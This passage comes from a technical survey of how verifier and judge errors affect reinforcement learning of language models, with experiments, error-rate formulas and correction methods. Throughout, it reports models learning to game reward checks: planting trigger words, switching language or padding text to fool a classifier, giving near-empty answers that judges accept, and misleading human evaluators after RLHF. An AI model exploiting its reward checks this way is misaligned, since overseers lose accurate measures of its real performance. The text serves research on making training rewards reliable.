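| 10 | 97% | over 99% | −0.10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% | 100% | −0.10 | 91% |
| 40 | 65% | 100% | −0.10 | 94% |
| 60 | 20% | 100% | −0.10 | 98% |

Early on, the feature is so rare that its growth has little effect. Training removes the wrong answers that the verifier can detect, and accuracy rises to nearly 98%. Almost all the remaining wrong answers have the feature. The verifier now accepts 100% of wrong answers but only 90% of right ones, so J is −0.1, and answers with the feature gradually replace the others. Acceptance rises throughout, so a designer who measured J before training and then watched the reward would not notice the problem.

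J still gives the right direction at each moment, so accuracy peaks when J crosses zero, at about time 6.8. Rad and colleagues likewise note that error rates may drift, in which case their equation describes only the current direction. In their version of GRPO without the penalty, a kind's current probability counts a second time, so a rare feature would take far longer to spread.

This result depends on the verifier accepting wrong answers with the feature slightly more often than right answers. If it accepted every right answer too, both kinds would grow at the same rate, and training would end with 99% right answers and 1% wrong ones with the feature. J would still fall to zero, because the verifier would accept all the remaining wrong answers. A falling J during training can therefore mean either that an exploit is spreading or that the model has stopped making the mistakes the verifier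 can catch. A designer can tell these apart only by measuring true accuracy with an independent check.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports the same sequence in a neural policy. Its experiments vary the initial share of hacks but hold the verifier's initial acceptance rate at two thirds. Late in training, correctness can begin to fall while acceptance is still rising, which the paper defines as reward hacking.

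An experiment by Egashira and colleagues also shows that a lower initial error rate can produce a worse model. They halved the tolerance of a checker that accepted results close to the right one, so that it tolerated only overestimates or only underestimates. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, and none that the old one would have rejected. But both models did worse with it, especially OLMo. When the checker accepted errors on both sides, the models still aimed for the right value, but the one-sided tolerance seems to have taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

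### Wrongful rejections

When a model learns to avoid wrongful rejections, the verifier becomes more accurate on that model's answers. Under the bracket rule in the first table, the model stopped using the bracket and then received correct verdicts, and Qwen lost less than half a point of accuracy. In the opposite version, where the verifier rejected right answers without the bracket, OLMo ended at 84.6%, nine points below its clean result, so 500 updates were not always enough to make up for the delay.

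Even an extreme rule of this kind did not prevent learning. Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though much later than they would have with a correct checker, and both also learned habits from the error that a designer would not want.

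A model can't avoid a rejection that depends only on the question. If the verifier rejects every answer in one subject, no answer earns more than any other, so the model learns nothing from those questions. Ordinary checking errors can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a rule-based mathematics checker in which 38.5% of a large sample of rejected answers were correct. Training on the checker's verdicts slowed early learning and produced a model about 2.6 points less accurate than one trained with many of the wrongful rejections corrected.

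Wrongful acceptance still seems to do more harm than wrongful rejection. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) degraded an exact verifier in seven ways and trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of rule-based programs. Across four of the degraded verifiers, damage grew 2.3 times as fast with errors that favoured acceptance as with errors that favoured rejection. The result comes from one task and one training method, but the difference is in the direction the planted errors would suggest.

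### Leaky tests that models did not learn to exploit

Planted triggers are easy to exploit because they work on every question, while natural errors are often more scattered. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured the effect of such natural errors on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version adds about a hundred tests per exercise. Before training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

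The study trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 exercises with one set of tests or the other, using five runs of 400 updates for each set. The models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the other set. On 292 other exercises, scored with extra tests, they did only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 points better.

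In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so GRPO gave positive advantages only to programs that failed them. Even so, the share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. A detailed audit found that only about half of these programs were actually wrong. The extra tests also had defects, and some used inputs that the exercise did not allow.

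One reason may be that wrong programs had no advantage over right ones. When a group contained both, they received the same reward from the original tests, as in the variant of the example where the verifier accepts every right answer. A second reason is that the wrong programs had little in common. In the exercise that produced the most lasting errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search found no sign of deliberate shortcuts. The models already produced most of these wrong outputs before training. Training on the leaky tests apparently failed to correct these mistakes but did not teach new ones.

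*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts two accounts of wrongful acceptance, one in which a model inherits its hacks from the untrained version and one in which RL amplifies them. It notes that training on other questions can affect a hack only through the parameters that all questions share. This may explain why the leaky tests and the planted words had different effects. Each time a model gets approval for writing "python" on one sum, it becomes more likely to write "python" on the next. A program that doesn't handle empty lists may pass one exercise's tests, but the same omission doesn't help the model pass an exercise about prime numbers.

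If this is right, a model will be able to exploit a fixed checker's natural errors when the same strategy works across many tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which models had to find the general rule behind a set of logic examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Some of the trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Their reward and true performance diverged from about the 250th update.

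The MBPP result is also less reassuring than the small difference of 0.20 points suggests. Training on either set of tests improved accuracy by only about two points on exercises the model had not trained on, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the benefit. The exercises are short, and the models have at most 1.5 billion parameters. Runs of 800 updates with two other models showed no increase in wrong programs, but for one of those models a rise of four points would probably have gone undetected. A more capable model might work out which cases a test suite is likely to leave out, and could use that strategy everywhere.

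### Training on the model's own wrong answers

Errors in an answer key also have no general trigger, but the model may already tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a key made from apparently wrong answers that the same model had produced. They first removed the 16.4% of these answers that turned out to be right, which left 12,769 problems with persistent errors in the key.

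Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When given several attempts at each problem, it also solved fewer problems than it had before training.

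Gupta and Joshi class these errors with the ones a model can't exploit, but the model collected 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones. The wrong answers in those keys were the model's own, and training made it more confident in them. It had no way, however, to earn approval for wrong answers on problems it had not seen. Accuracy declined but did not collapse as it did with "python", perhaps because the rewarded solutions were wrong for many different reasons and most of their steps were probably sound mathematics.

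A wrong key can do harm even when the model is unlikely to produce it. Zhu and Kang also tried keys chosen at random from the numbers 1 to 1,000. The model could seldom have matched these, but they did more damage, with accuracy falling 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

Human mistakes also reduced accuracy. The researchers checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected the 62% that had errors. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. A correction method designed for random errors did not consistently help.

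### Judging models and human evaluators

A judging model reads the whole answer, so its verdict can depend on many more features of the answer than a test suite's can. Gupta and Joshi report that language models trained on judging models' verdicts have ended up giving nearly empty answers, which the judges accepted. In one set of ten runs on mathematics problems, five collapsed, most of them in this way.

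In another experiment that the survey covers, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases less related to the task. This fits the arithmetic results, where a trigger spread more easily if it already appeared in the kind of answer the model was learning to give.

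Human evaluators can also become less accurate after a model trains for approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on a reward that imitates human preferences. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, which is worse than chance, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, mainly because they accepted more wrong answers. A model trained on correct rewards misled them far less often when it was wrong, so flaws in the reward seem to have been responsible, and not just the model's greater fluency.

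Work on AI overseers has since found similar shifts. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Neither model was training on the verifier's verdicts, so the difference reflects their ability rather than a learned exploit. In a second study, a model trained on the verdicts of a weak judge, which marked medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the judge began to credit the model's answers with meeting criteria that its earlier answers had not met. At first 39% of these new credits were wrong, and later 65% were. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

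A stronger judge may not help when the answers come from an equally strong model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, could tell correct programs from wrongly accepted ones without running them. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a random correct program above a random wrongly accepted one, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 89% and 79% on programs from a small model, but 62% and 64% on their own programs. They did about equally badly on each other's programs, but the comparison did not settle whether a judge is worse at assessing its own work.

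## How much is gained by making approval more accurate?

With real verifiers, more accurate approval has usually added one to three points to a trained model's accuracy, and occasionally nearly seven. The gain is much larger when the fix prevents a collapse. A designer can keep the same verifier and adjust each update for the verifier's known error rates, or switch to one that makes fewer mistakes.

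### Correcting the update for known error rates

Write v for the verdict (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), f for the false positive rate and n for the false negative rate. The backward correction, a two-level case of the confusion-matrix method described earlier, replaces v with

r̂ = (v − f) / J.

The corrected reward averages 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, because their average verdicts are f + J and f. But its variance grows as J shrinks:

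good answers: n(1 − n) / J²
bad answers: f(1 − f) / J².

Good and bad answers differ by only 1 in true reward. If f is 30% and n is 20%, J is 0.5 and the corrected reward for a bad answer has a standard deviation of 0.92. If f rises to 40% and n to 50%, J falls to 0.1 and the standard deviation rises to 4.9.

This correction alone leaves every advantage unchanged under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes f and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes J. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct verdicts would have had. They estimate the variance of correct verdicts by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that comes from errors. In the example with J = 0.5 and half of the answers good, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.99, and subtracting the 0.74 that comes from errors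 leaves 0.25. The estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the verifier accepts one answer in five, the estimated variance is −0.08, and the method has to substitute a small positive number.

In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all questions, so their correction is equivalent to a higher learning rate with a weaker KL penalty. A fair control would be an uncorrected run with the learning rate and KL penalty changed to match. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe another correction method as effectively a change in learning rate.

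The table shows how many points the correction gained under Dr. GRPO when El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors to correct verdicts.

| Model and test | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10.4 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | – | 3.6 | – | 4.9 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | – | 0.7 | – | 0.5 | – |
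| Qwen3-4B, MATH | – | 5.7 | – | 6.7 | – |

For Qwen3-0.6B, the correction recovered more than half of the lost accuracy at J = 0.5 but less than a third at J = 0.1, as expected given the growing variance. The result for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.7 is harder to explain, because the model reached 71.0% with the correction, five points more than with correct verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation. The difference could also be due to chance, since each setting had only one random seed.

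To use the method with real reward models, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training questions, corrupted half of the correct answers and counted the reward model's mistakes. On GSM8K, the correction gained 2.3 to 6.7 points under Dr. GRPO. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of bad programs, and the correction gained 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

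One of their comparisons suggests that chance differences between runs are large. Under ordinary GRPO, the backward correction alone should change nothing, yet with one reward model, accuracy was 76.5% without it and 72.8% with it. The full correction reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the 3.7-point gap between those two runs.

### A correction that needs only one error rate

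Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed both the backward correction and a forward one. The forward correction reweights the pushes on the model's parameters so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with correct verdicts. It requires only the false negative rate. A short calculation shows how this is possible. Give every accepted answer a weight of n and every rejected answer a weight of n − 1. The average weights are then

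good answers: (1 − n)n + n(n − 1) = 0
bad answers: fn + (1 − f)(n − 1) = −J.

Bad answers become less likely relative to good ones whenever J is above zero, and f affects only the size of the update. The forward correction doesn't divide by J, so its weights stay between −1 and 1 however poor the verifier is. This fits Cai and colleagues' report that the correction remained stable under heavier noise. Both weights differ from the verdicts by the same constant. Subtracting the group mean would remove that constant, so the correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation.

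To estimate n during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects, about 10% of them according to Gupta and Joshi. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejections and finds 10 of them correct. That implies the checker wrongly rejected about 100 of 500 good answers, so n is 20%. This estimate assumes the small model is reliable. If it had the error rates of the language-model verifier in the first section, which accepts a third of bad answers, the estimate for the same 1,000 answers would be about 39%.

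Gupta and Joshi report that when the errors depended on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

Both corrections fail when errors depend on the question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested the forward correction on an answer key in which half the entries were the model's own wrong answers, and gave it the true error rates. Neither this correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on a correct key. With human errors in database queries, the corrected models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on clean data, and one large model did worse with the correction than without it.

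Correcting for the average error rate can't repair the damage from wrong answer keys, because the correction treats questions with right and wrong keys alike. A designer who knew which keys were wrong could fix them instead. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the keys is the only remedy that worked.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable error, but the arithmetic is discouraging. The verifier described earlier accepts 80% of good answers, 15% of ordinary bad answers and 90% of bad answers with a special phrase. With the overall rates of f = 30% and J = 0.5, the backward correction gives these three groups average rewards of 1.0, −0.3 and 1.2, so bad answers with the phrase still earn the most.

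### Buying a better verifier

In *TinyV* (2025), the study mentioned earlier, 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. To reduce these errors, it uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. In another study, a similar combination of checker and model produced a gain of 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

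According to the survey, *TinyV* gives no false positive rate for its own model. That rate matters because rechecking rejected answers can only add acceptances, including wrongful ones. Suppose the rule-based checker wrongly rejects 10.4% of good answers and accepts no bad ones, and the language-model verifier from the first section rechecks its rejections. If their mistakes are independent, wrongful rejections fall to 1.7% of good answers, but wrongful acceptances rise to 33.6% of bad ones, and J drops from 0.90 to 0.65. On science questions, rule-based checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of correct answers. If the checker recognised half of them, the same second check would raise J from 0.50 to 0.58.

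*xVerify* (2025) trained a family of models to judge answers. They are far more accurate than Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, but Gupta and Joshi report a gain of only 0.8 points when one of them replaced Math-Verify as the reward. One reason is that the models being trained learn to put their answers in the box Math-Verify looks for, which avoids wrongful rejections. Another may be that xVerify's advantage is smallest on numerical answers, which are the usual kind in mathematics training. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested both on 2,000 answers that people had checked. Math-Verify judged 86% of numerical answers correctly, but only 55% of multiple-choice answers and 52% of text answers. The largest xVerify model scored 94%, 95% and 89%.

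Repairs that target the specific errors a model exploits have achieved more. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned on short strings known to fool it. Averaged over ten training runs, its false positives fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 9% to 31% of the time.

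More accurate judging also can't fix flawed criteria. In a study of medical answers, a strong judge applied its list of criteria reliably, but judges without the list preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. As with outcome-based approval, greater accuracy helps only if the verdict measures what the designer wants.

### How accurate must a judge be?

Yan and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts training results. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question. They repeated the training with four language models as judges and with Math-Verify. Each judge compared the answer with a reference. They then measured the results on three other sets of problems, which the paper shows as curves. Gupta and Joshi's summary of these curves is that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made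 the model worse than before training, while those at 92% or more improved it.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

Half of the benchmark's answers are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1 if the judge always gives a verdict. If the judge's errors were random, a J of 0.62 should only slow learning. The decline suggests that Qwen3-1.7B made mistakes that the model being trained could exploit, or that it judged the training answers much less accurately than the benchmark answers. Qwen3-1.7B scored 51.5% on a harder benchmark that Yan and colleagues built from answers on which strong judges disagreed, while rejecting every answer would have scored 70.9%.

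The thresholds of 81% and 92% therefore describe four judges in one experiment. The boundary for these judges lies somewhere between those figures, and other judges might have a different boundary.

Giving a judge a reference answer can improve its accuracy more than using a larger model. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% when it had no reference. Qwen3-1.7B with a reference was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B without one, even though Qwen3-235B is more than a hundred times larger.

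### Occasional access to a trusted verifier

A designer may have a reliable verifier that is impractical to use all the time. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested occasional use of a correct checker by substituting it for the faulty one at regular intervals. Where the planted error had caused a plateau, using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where the error had caused a collapse, using it on every tenth step only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. With 256 answers per step and 500 steps, that is 12,800 trusted verdicts to turn the plateau into a delay and 64,000 to prevent the collapse.

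In most cases the model kept producing the trigger, and the faulty checker's false positive rate still rose to 100%. Suppose honest answers are right with probability h. Adding the trigger to an honest answer raises its chance of acceptance from h to 1 on faulty steps and changes nothing on trusted steps, so the model gains by answering honestly and including the trigger. Once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty checker accepts them all, and the model learns only from the trusted steps.

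Collapse may be harder to prevent for the same reason that a trigger did more harm when it worked more often. If the trigger leads to answers that are nearly always wrong, they win approval on 90% of steps when every tenth step is trusted, and on half of the steps when every second one is. Honest work must be right more often than those rates to earn more approval, although GRPO's normalisation would change the exact thresholds.

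Choosing carefully which problems receive trusted verdicts may reduce the number of verdicts needed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used the majority vote of a model's own answers as the answer key. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers selected those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Fewer false positives or a higher J?

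Two verifiers with the same J can reward very different answers. Suppose a strict verifier accepts half of the good answers and no bad ones, while a lenient one accepts all the good answers and half of the bad ones. Both have a J of 0.5. If a model gets 10 of 100 answers right, the strict verifier rewards 5 good answers, while the lenient one rewards 10 good and 45 bad. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are good, is 100% for the strict verifier and 18% for the lenient one. If the model gets 90 right, the lenient verifier's precision rises to 95%.

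The strict verifier leaves the model less to learn from on hard questions. When one answer in ten is good, it rejects all eight answers in a group 66% of the time, compared with 43% for a perfect verifier, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is rejected.

The choice is harder when the more precise verifier has the lower J. Suppose one verifier accepts 2% of bad answers and 50% of good ones, so that J is 0.48, and another accepts 30% and 90%, so that J is 0.60. The equation of Rad and colleagues gives these learning speeds under GRPO, relative to a perfect verifier:

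| Good answers | More precise, J = 0.48 | Less precise, J = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 38% |
| 50% | 55% | 61% |
| 90% | 29% | 49% |

When errors are random, precision therefore matters more than J while the model usually fails, and less later. Under Dr. GRPO the speed is J, so the less precise verifier, which has the higher J, is better throughout.

In most of the experiments described earlier, including the code-generation runs and the robot judge, false positives were more harmful than false negatives. The main exception is *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. Its school-level problems may have been easy enough that J mattered more than precision.

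Plesner and colleagues advise designers to prioritise precision, while Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise J rather than precision alone. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement. The theory behind J assumes random errors, and J is the better guide when errors are random, except on hard questions under GRPO. If a model might exploit the errors, the case for precision is stronger, because the model learns to produce answers that are wrongly accepted and avoid answers that are wrongly rejected. Training may therefore raise a false positive rate of 2% and lower a false negative rate of 40%.

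A verifier's low precision does less harm when its verdict is only one influence on the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it accepted an answer. Using it to adjust the weights in a majority vote improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it to discard answers made results worse.

### Why accuracy measured before training can mislead

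Following either recommendation would have meant choosing the worse of two reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues used. AceMath-7B-RM had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a J of 0.59, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model had a false positive rate of 21.6% and a J of 0.46. Yet without correction, training with the Llama reward model produced the more accurate model in all three comparisons, by 1.7, 4.1 and 11.5 points. The false positive rates and J values were measured on artificially corrupted answers, and the models being trained may have made quite different mistakes.

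Error rates also shift during training, because the model changes which answers the verifier checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If a tenth of a model's correct answers are to problems in the hardest quarter and the rest are to problems in the easiest, the false negative rate is 5.4%. If the model improves until half of its correct answers are to the hardest problems, the rate rises to about 25%.

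The rate of wrongful acceptances can change more abruptly, as the planted triggers showed, and a sample taken beforehand may not contain the answers that matter. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the false positive rate on about 747 bad answers. If one bad answer in a thousand contained a trigger, a sample of that size would have about an even chance of including one, and even then a single acceptance would look negligible.

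Measuring the rates again during training requires new labels, and a poor verifier requires more of them. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, estimating J to within 20% of its true value, at 95% confidence, takes about 880 good and 880 bad answers when J is 0.5, and about 22,000 of each when J is 0.1.

Accuracy scores also give every mistake the same weight. Shang, Strauss and Wei (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that reward errors should instead be classified by their effect on what the model learns. On VerifyBench, Qwen2.5-72B has an accuracy of 92% as a judge and GPT-4o 93%. But Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-72B accepted, on average, 67% of answers that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase, while GPT-4o accepted 15%. In a training run with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the model's answers eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:".
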